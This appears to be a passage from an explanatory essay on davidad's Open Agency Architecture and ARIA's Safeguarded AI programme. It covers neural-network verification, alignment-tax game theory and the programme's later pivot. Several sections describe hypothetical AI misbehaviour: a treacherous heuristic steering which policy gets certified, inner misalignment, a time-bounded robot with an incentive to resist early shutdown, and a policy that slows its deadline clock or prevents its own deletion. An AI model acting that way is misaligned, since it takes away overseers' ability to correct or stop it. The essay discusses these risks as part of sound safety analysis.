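| [0.5, 1] | 0.75 | Too high, so split |
| [0.5, 0.75] | 0.5 | Passes |
| [0.75, 1] | 0.4375 | Passes |

The true maximum is only 0.25, at x = 0.5. The first limit is much too high because it combines the largest value of x with the smallest value of x², and no single x has both. Smaller intervals reduce this error. The three intervals that pass cover the whole range, which proves the claim.

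A bad heuristic that kept slicing pieces 0.01 wide off the left would need 64 slices before the remaining interval passed, so the proof would have 65 pieces instead of 3. But no heuristic could prove the false claim that x − x² ≤ 0.2. Some interval has to contain 0.5, where the true value is 0.25, so a valid limit for that interval must be at least 0.25.

Verification tools apply the same idea to neural networks. They calculate a limit on the output for a whole region of inputs. If the limit is too loose, they split the region or separately consider the cases where a particular neuron is on or off. With 100 undecided neurons there could be 2¹⁰⁰ cases, or about 10³⁰. Good splits can remove almost all of them early, so with a clever heuristic, a proof that would otherwise take longer than a lifetime could take a minute. This is why davidad wants capable AI to supply the heuristic.

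### What a dishonest helper could do

This arrangement is also part of davidad's answer to collusion. AIs that only suggest where to split have what he calls a "pretty ineffectual causal channel" for coordinating with each other or seeking power in the real world.

A treacherous heuristic could still influence which policy has a certificate by the deadline, by finding proofs quickly for one policy and slowly for another. But both policies would have to meet the same specification, so this would be dangerous only if the favoured policy exploited something missing from the specification or the world model.

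davidad gives a similar answer to inner misalignment, in which a network learns a goal other than the one its designers trained it for, behaves well in training, and pursues its own goal when circumstances change. He regards this as one of several explanations for why a capable system might behave badly on unfamiliar inputs. The behaviour does the damage, and a proof about all inputs would rule it out whichever explanation is true. A model checker works with the entire network, whereas a human interpreting it can study only the parts that make sense to humans.

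This is a strong reply, and much of the plan's appeal comes from it. But it works only if the checker can verify the whole of a capable policy, since a proof about most of the network would leave the usual worry about the rest.

### How large a network can anyone verify?

In 2023 Kolly and Segerie were encouraged that the best verification methods had gone from handling about a hundred neurons in 2017 to networks of a million neurons in 2022. But model checking for policies trained by reinforcement learning was still limited to simple environments, and they weren't sure it could scale up within a few years.

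The 2025 verification competition included an image classifier with 138 million parameters. The best tools were converging on branch and bound, with the bounds calculated quickly on graphics processors, so davidad picked the right technique. Yet Kaulen and colleagues still call neural network verification "an open problem".

The parameter count is a poor guide to how close this comes to the OAA. For the largest network, the task was to determine whether small changes to the pixels of a given picture, sometimes a single pixel, could make the network misclassify it. A policy for a city has to be safe in every state it might encounter. Another set of problems in the competition, called cersyve, is much closer to that requirement. It combines a control policy, the dynamics of the system it controls and a safety constraint, and the task is to determine whether safety holds across the whole bounded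 state space. Those networks have between 1,000 and 4,000 parameters, and two to six numbers describe the state, far fewer than a water system with a few dozen pumps needs.

Transformers, the type of network behind language models, are especially difficult to verify. The winning tool's team also proposed the competition's problems on vision transformers, for which it cut the networks down to two or three layers and about 70,000 parameters and allowed each pixel to change by at most 1/255 of its range. This matters because the explainer's policy search starts from pretrained language models. Current tools are far from able to verify a finished policy that resembles a language model, though they may already be good enough for a small controller for one pump.

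The tools also make mistakes. Under the stricter scoring, three of the seven gave answers in the main track that were wrong or lacked a required counterexample. One of them accounted for 55 of the 62 cases. It relies on sampling, so its developer describes its "safe" verdicts as unsound. Some counterexamples worked on one computer but not on another because the machines rounded numbers differently. The organisers hope eventually to require a proof with every verdict that a property holds. The OAA would need that from the start, because anyone relying on a verdict without a proof has to trust the whole tool.

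### 123 software libraries

Proofs about ordinary software have advanced much faster. In October 2026, Anthropic and the formal-methods company Theorem had the AI model Claude prove security properties in the compiled code of 123 open-source libraries. Anthropic's *LLMs are making formal software verification feasible at a much larger scale* (2026) reports that Claude also found bugs that had gone undetected for years.

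The project began with fuzz tests, which feed a program many unusual inputs to see whether it crashes. Claude turned these tests into formal specifications and proved that, for every input below a set size, each program finishes normally without a crash, a memory error or a failed assertion. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Details Claude's No-Crash Proofs for 239 Fuzz-Test Entry Points* (2026) reports that the proofs cover 239 test programs and inputs under 64 megabytes, in a modelled environment of RISC-V processors and Linux.

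The proofs run to about 180 million lines, according to figures in OpenNET's *Аnthropic развивает технику для формальной верификации существующего ПО при помощи AI* (2026), a Russian technology news report. A program of 18,000 instructions needed about 600,000 lines, or 33 per instruction. No human team would write proofs that long, but nobody has to read them because a program called Rocq checks them. Kolly and Segerie had suggested scaling up software verification as an intermediate step towards the OAA, and this work is close to that.

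Kleppmann (2025) explains in *Prediction* that language models suit this work because the checker rejects any nonsense they write and they can try again. The same would apply to proofs about a city, but a city is harder to model. A processor's designers decide what each instruction does, so a formal model of it can be almost exact, whereas nobody designed a city's river or residents. The specification was also unusually easy to obtain, since the fuzz tests already existed and hardly anyone disputes that a program shouldn't crash. These programs are also ordinary code, divided into functions that do identifiable jobs. A proof about a trained policy is harder to organise because the policy is a mass of numbers with no such divisions.

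The project is therefore good evidence that untrusted AI can produce enormous proofs, but weaker evidence that anyone can prove much about a capable neural network. It would help the OAA most directly with conventional software, such as the simulator and the environment that confines the planner.

Even for software, the assumptions outside a proof can fail. *Lean proved this program was correct; then I found a bug* reports that fuzz tests on a verified version of the compression library zlib found a memory error in the runtime of Lean, the language used to write and verify the library. Tolmach and Klaus (2026) argue in *The proof is in the spec* that as proofs become easier to produce, the bottleneck moves to specifications, models and assumptions. For davidad's plan, easier proofs would make Model-Checking Feasibility more believable but leave Scientific and Deontic Sufficiency about as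 hard as before.

### A timer without a button

Even a certified policy has to stop at some point, but an AI that is rewarded for working has a reason to keep working, and perhaps to prevent people from switching it off. Alignment researchers call a system corrigible if it lets people correct it or shut it down, and there is no generally accepted way to build one. The Time-Bounded Optimization Thesis avoids this problem by giving the policy a deadline.

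The reward becomes negative after a set time unless the system has shut down. Suppose a repair robot earns 1 point for each minute of useful work in the first 60 minutes and loses 1 point for each minute it runs after that. It gets 60 points if it stops on time and 50 if it runs for 70 minutes. A policy that maximises the score will therefore shut the robot down at 60 minutes.

Suppose an operator wants to stop the robot after 20 minutes because it is digging in the wrong street. The robot would lose 40 points by stopping, so the reward gives it an incentive to resist. The method therefore provides a shutdown timer but no shutdown button. A button would have to work whenever people pressed it, and the policy would need to have no incentive to interfere.

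The lack of a button matters more the longer the timer runs. Kolly and Segerie suggest a minute for a narrow policy and a week for the top-level one. A robot that will stop within a minute has little need for a button. But davidad's original post allowed the founding coalition to give the top-level policy "some number of decades", long enough to solve a more ambitious form of alignment, and over that time the lack of a button would be a serious defect. The limits on harm would also have to last for decades, but davidad's optimism, as the explainer reports it, was about finding limits that keep people safe for a few weeks.

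A policy's actions can still have effects after its deadline. If a policy that manages a reservoir is scored only until Friday, it might empty the reservoir on Friday afternoon to meet its quota, so the desiderata have to cover the following weeks too. The world model also has to include the clock that sets the deadline, because a policy that could slow it would gain extra time.

The explainer adds other restrictions, such as confining a policy to one part of the environment or requiring several policies to agree before acting, as aircraft do with triple-redundant computers. People could also delete the top-level policy and repeat the earlier steps. Kolly and Segerie offer this as a remedy for malfunctions caused by bugs, rather than for misalignment. The distinction is sensible because a misaligned policy might prevent people from deleting it.

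## Would anyone pay for it, and what did ARIA do with it?

Even if all of davidad's technical hypotheses are true, somebody has to choose this way of building AI over a cheaper one. The extra cost, delay or lost performance of the safe route is called the alignment tax, and Kolly and Segerie's first criticism of the plan is that this tax is high.

### A year's wait

Writing the world model requires AI systems that are close to general intelligence, so the main work can't start until they exist. Their owners can then also use them to build something more powerful in the ordinary way. The OAA would be slower, because it adds a simulation, a negotiation and a proof to the training. The leading labs would therefore have to agree to stop building larger models for at least a year, or longer if the simulation needs a lot of computing power. If one lab refuses, or if general intelligence arrives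 earlier than expected, the plan could fail quickly.

The tax includes lost uses as well as delay. The sceptic who doubted that anyone could run a provably safe robot factory also asked whether the plan would rule out AIs that operate household robots, write software for people's computers, or design objects for manufacture. If it rules out all of these uses, a lab that adopts the OAA gives up much of what its customers would pay for, while its rivals keep selling it. The sceptic doubted that anyone would accept such a tax even if everything else worked.

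By the sceptic's account, davidad was much more optimistic about how much useful work existing AI could do. They seem to have disagreed about whether AI systems built before mid-2024 could run a Tesla factory for a year, without people, at more than a tenth of its normal productivity. If they could, the labs would lose less by waiting, since the models they already had would still have a lot of unused value. Even then, the sceptic saw no clear reason why it should be much easier to prove things about GPT-4 than about a far smarter system.

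### When does it pay to wait?

In ARIA's 2024 thesis, davidad assigned numbers to this choice. Two developers each choose between safe design and mainstream AI. An accident is worth 0 to both, winning the race with a mainstream AI that turns out to be aligned is worth 1, and losing to such an AI is worth 0.1. He assumes that mainstream AI has a 50% chance of ending in an accident, that safe design has a 0.6% chance, and that a safe developer beats a mainstream rival only 5% of the time.

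The tax lasts for ten years, during which safe design earns 16.9% of what mainstream AI would. After that the acute risk period is over and the safe developer can earn everything. With future income discounted at 5.33% a year, the first ten years make up about 40.5% of the total value, so safe design is worth:

0.169 × 0.405 + 1 × 0.595 ≈ 0.66

Once the chances of winning and of an accident are included, a developer can expect these payoffs:

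| | Rival chooses safe design | Rival chooses mainstream AI |
|---|---|---|
| Developer chooses safe design | 0.66 | 0.08 |
| Developer chooses mainstream AI | 0.51 | 0.28 |

For example, a developer who races against a safe rival wins 95% of the time but has an accident in half of those wins, so winning without an accident contributes 0.95 × 0.5 = 0.475 of the 0.51. The rest comes from the cases where the safe rival wins and shares the benefits.

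Game theorists call this a stag hunt, after two hunters who can catch a stag together but will each settle for a hare if they doubt the other. Safety is the better choice against a safe rival, and racing is the better choice against a racing one. If p is the probability that the rival chooses safety, it pays to do the same only if:

0.66p + 0.08(1 − p) > 0.51p + 0.28(1 − p)

This requires p to be above about 57%. It gets harder with several rivals, because a single defector can spoil the agreement. If five labs each have an independent 90% chance of keeping their word, the chance that all five do is only 59%.

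The result also depends heavily on the 50% chance of an accident, which davidad chose because it is the least confident estimate, not because of evidence about AI. If the chance were below about 34% and the other numbers stayed the same, racing would be the better choice even against a rival certain to be careful. In 2023 davidad had argued that leaders would join a coalition if they saw a "nontrivial" chance of catastrophe even if they won the race. Many people would call 10% nontrivial, but it is far below the level at which caution could be the better choice in his later model.

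The thesis sets looser conditions for a global agreement. Safe systems should yield more than 5% of unconstrained AI's potential value in the meantime, and the wait should be shorter than 15 years. One commenter called this a "95% safety tax", doubted that it would appeal to anyone, and concluded that the plan would probably also need worldwide enforcement. Someone replied that the 5% seemed to apply only until the end of the acute risk period.

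That does make the tax smaller than it sounds. By davidad's formula, losing 95% of the value for ten years means losing about 38% overall. But if the 95% loss lasts the full 15 years, the overall loss is 51%, and racing against a safe rival then has a slightly higher payoff than joining it, at 0.50 against 0.48. The discount rate also suits a patient investor, whereas a start-up that has to raise money next year will care mostly about the early years, when the tax is highest.

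### Who gets a seat?

The bargaining solver needs a list of stakeholders before it can find a policy they might all accept. Kolly and Segerie ask whether these would be countries, religions, ethnic groups, companies or generations, and whether people not yet born would count. Someone also has to decide how to represent each stakeholder, how much weight to give them, and how to measure what they would gain or lose.

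The mathematics can't settle who counts as a stakeholder. Under the Nash rule, if each of the European Union's 27 members is a stakeholder, the Union contributes 27 factors to the product of gains and the United States contributes one. Counting the Union as a single stakeholder could lead to a very different policy. davidad concedes that the plan needs a substantive answer to who gets high bargaining power, and gives citizens' assemblies and elected representatives as examples.

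He also thinks the bargaining would make a coalition attractive. Leaders will be more willing to join if they know how the result will be governed and expect it to be better for everyone than the status quo. Regulators could defend limits on computing power on grounds of fairness as well as safety. Since labs are good at different parts of the design, they could divide the work, as countries did for the International Space Station. This is a better offer than asking labs to slow down in return for nothing, but it will appeal least to the lab that expects to win the race.

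Kolly and Segerie add that the work could be useful even if the plan fails, because research on world models and human wishes could help other approaches. They also say that much of the research suits academics and that the plan addresses deliberate misuse as well as accidents. One supporter, who had spent more than 20 hours with davidad over two months, promised to put personal time and resources into the plan and gave it a 10–20% chance of becoming a credible alternative to scaled-up language models within a couple of years. That is lower than the 30% chance davidad gave the whole plan of working in time, even though becoming credible is a much easier test.

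### Ahead on politics, behind on technology

The explainer's fastest schedule began with academic experiments in the third quarter of 2023 and projects inside AI companies in the fourth. The labs would then formally agree to invest more in the OAA, preferably in late 2024 or 2025 and no later than 2028. Kolly and Segerie's annex describes this agreement as "the critical thing". Securing it would require allies inside the labs, introductions to their chief executives, and a public manifesto signed by famous researchers. An international consortium would follow by 2029, early enough that people who want rapid AI progress wouldn't experience it as a slowdown.

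About two years later, Segerie judged the plan on track politically but behind technically. davidad had gone almost straight to the third stage by winning ARIA funding and publishing a manifesto with Yoshua Bengio, Stuart Russell, Max Tegmark and others. The manifesto, *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (May 2024), set out a general framework for AI with a world model, a safety specification and a verifier. A large team of mathematicians was working on the modelling language, but Segerie had seen no AI heuristics for the solver and no toy prototype.

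Segerie described the labs' agreement as "almost here", which seems generous, since a government grant and a position paper don't commit any lab to wait. He was less hopeful about the final stage, because international coordination had turned out to be an even bigger bottleneck than he expected, and politicians weren't seriously considering a "CERN for AI", a shared international laboratory. He still thought this was the only plan that could produce an AI powerful enough to end the acute risk period, and do so somewhat democratically, but he thought it probably wouldn't happen in time. He suggested it might survive in a weaker form, with ordinary software engineering in place of formal verification.

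### A gatekeeper for each job

The 2024 thesis kept the old ambition as a distant goal, with defending humanity against rogue AIs as one eventual use of the technology. ARIA's more modest first target was a gatekeeper, an AI system that lets another AI act in a given application only within proven limits. Each application, such as an electricity grid or a medicine supply chain, would have its own world model, specification and certificate, so nobody would need a model of the whole world or a policy for it.

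davidad also chose applications in which the modelling would be relatively easy. The science had to be settled, the important quantities measurable, and the system not too sensitive to small disturbances. There also had to be an existing method to compare the new one with.

The thesis gives an example specification in which the probability that someone is harmed under the AI's control, but would not have been harmed if the AI had done nothing, must be below 1 in 10,000. This standard counts only the difference made by the system's own actions, which the OAA did only as an exception for the period just after deployment.

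Another idea in the thesis could reduce the difficulty of verifying large networks. Suppose a neural network is about to reroute power on a grid. A fast verifier first checks that a simple backup controller could still return the grid to a safe state afterwards. If the verifier can't confirm this in time, the backup takes over, and the previous check has shown that it can recover. The proof then relies on the backup and the verifier, so the network itself can stay unproved. This works well if there is a safe state to return to. A grid operator can usually find one by disconnecting some customers, but a plan to stop every dangerous AI project in the world might not have one.

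ARIA divided the work into three technical areas, each meant to answer a particular doubt. Scaffolding (TA1) responded to doubts that anyone could formally specify safety in the real world. Machine Learning (TA2) responded to doubts that training a provably safe system could ever be competitive, and Applications (TA3) to doubts that anyone would use one.

| Part of the OAA | Original ARIA area | Position by mid-2026 |
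|---|---|---|
| Modelling language, version control, proof checker | TA1 | ARIA expanded this work |
| Tools for stating wishes and reviewing models | TA1 | ARIA continues this work |
| AI modellers and proof searchers | TA2 | ARIA expects general-purpose AI to do the job |
| Training policies that a checker can certify | TA2 | ARIA cancelled the dedicated effort |
| Stakeholder bargaining | TA2 | Research continues under TA1 |
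| Deployed policies | TA3 | Cybersecurity comes first |

davidad wanted a single secure institution to do the machine-learning work, with strict controls on what it published. A method that makes AI reliably meet any specification would work for a malicious specification too. The tools in TA1, by contrast, were to be open source, so that rival developers or countries could check each other's certificates.

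ARIA began with a £3.5 million funding call for TA1 (ARIA, 2024). The University of Oxford's *Oxford researchers awarded ARIA funding to develop safety-first AI* (2025) reports that by April 2025 ARIA was also funding nine teams to work on applications. One of these teams, led by the start-up HASH, interviewed more than 80 people who work in medicine supply chains and built mathematical models of what they do. This was useful preparation, but still far from having a gatekeeper in control of a system.

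### Why ARIA changed course

In November 2025 ARIA stopped the machine-learning area shortly before applications for its main phase closed. davidad explains in ARIA's *AI progress and a Safeguarded AI pivot* (2025) that he had told colleagues he would probably choose none of the applicants. ARIA's chief technology officer asked, "What if we just stop it right now?" Every frontier model of the past year had been more capable than davidad expected, and he now thought the labs would soon produce many of the abilities he had planned to fund. ARIA later moved the £18 million set aside for this work to tooling.

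The saving made sense for modelling and proof search, which general-purpose models were already learning to do. It made less sense for training policies that a checker can certify, because labs have strong commercial reasons to make their models more capable but much less reason to make them easy to prove things about.

ARIA then dropped the second phase of its grid and supply-chain applications but allowed existing projects to finish. ARIA explains on its programme page that rapid progress had falsified the hypothesis that "high-risk dual-use AI might not be made openly available". A gatekeeper offers much less protection if an attacker can get an equally dangerous AI without one. ARIA adds in its May 2026 thesis that a timely international consensus on gatekeepers had become less likely, so the programme would try to make society more resilient instead.

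Fast AI progress therefore made the technical part of davidad's plan easier and the political part harder. Segerie had seen the opposite, with the politics further along than the technology.

By the end of April 2026, Nora Ammann had taken over from davidad as the programme's director. Ammann had been its technical specialist since before the launch, and davidad became its technical advisor. ARIA presents the handover as part of its normal system of fixed terms, which typically last three years with a possible two-year extension, so davidad's departure as director is weak evidence about what he thought of the plan.

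### Firewalls instead of gatekeepers

The programme now has until the end of 2027 to show that AI can help produce verified software and hardware for important systems. ARIA has put £22 million into eight cybersecurity projects, with goals ranging from containing AI agents to protecting code on millions of Android devices. davidad's leading idea in 2025 was a verified firewall for power grids, water systems and air traffic control, where internet connections have replaced dedicated wires.

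Cost has long kept such software rare. Ammann's *From Patching Bugs to Proving Them Gone* (2026) gives the example of seL4, a small operating-system core whose 9,300 lines of code took about 27 person-years to verify, or roughly 340 lines per person per year. AI-written proofs, like those for the 123 software libraries, could greatly reduce this part of the alignment tax.

Cybersecurity also avoids most of the coordination problem. A waterworks that installs a good verified firewall becomes safer whether or not anyone else installs one, so it doesn't have to trust a rival first. The results should also be easier to judge, because an independent team will attack the funded systems in every eight-week cycle. But the OAA was meant to prevent labs from building a catastrophic AI, which a firewall can't do.

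The new thesis keeps much of the OAA's design. ARIA still wants a common language for world models that can express Knightian uncertainty, along with certificates, monitoring after deployment and ways for stakeholders to bargain over acceptable risks. ARIA's *Funded projects* lists Kosoy's project as closed, but other teams are still working on world models and certificates. The programme no longer relies on an agreement that powerful AI should act only through gatekeepers, and it does not aim to build the policy that would end the acute risk period.

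The programme has also become more dependent on ordinary alignment. ARIA says how much help it can get from AI agents depends on how aligned and reliable they are, and it lists as an open question whether frontier models will stay reasonably steerable through 2030. The proof checker still protects against false proofs, but a treacherous agent could seriously damage a software project without getting a false proof accepted.

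### davidad's second thoughts

davidad has since moved further from his original plan. He once called himself "the most formal-verification of the formal-verification guys" in AI safety. In July 2026 he discussed his new approach on a podcast, The Cognitive Revolution's *Alignment with Awakening* (2026). He no longer considers global coordination around the safe use of AI plausible, though he still regards verified software and the tools for proving things about it as essential.

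He now places his hopes in the AI systems themselves. He asks whether aligned AIs can recognise shared notions of what is good, form coalitions to defend them, and resist training that rewards them for fooling a verifier. Alongside this, he has moved towards moral realism, the view that some moral claims are true whatever anyone thinks of them. He now puts the chance of an AI catastrophe at 5%.

The OAA was meant to make the planner's intentions irrelevant, whereas the new approach needs at least some AIs to have good intentions and keep those intentions under pressure. The new approach may be more politically realistic, since it doesn't require every leading lab to wait, but a proof checker can't be used to verify that those AIs have good intentions.
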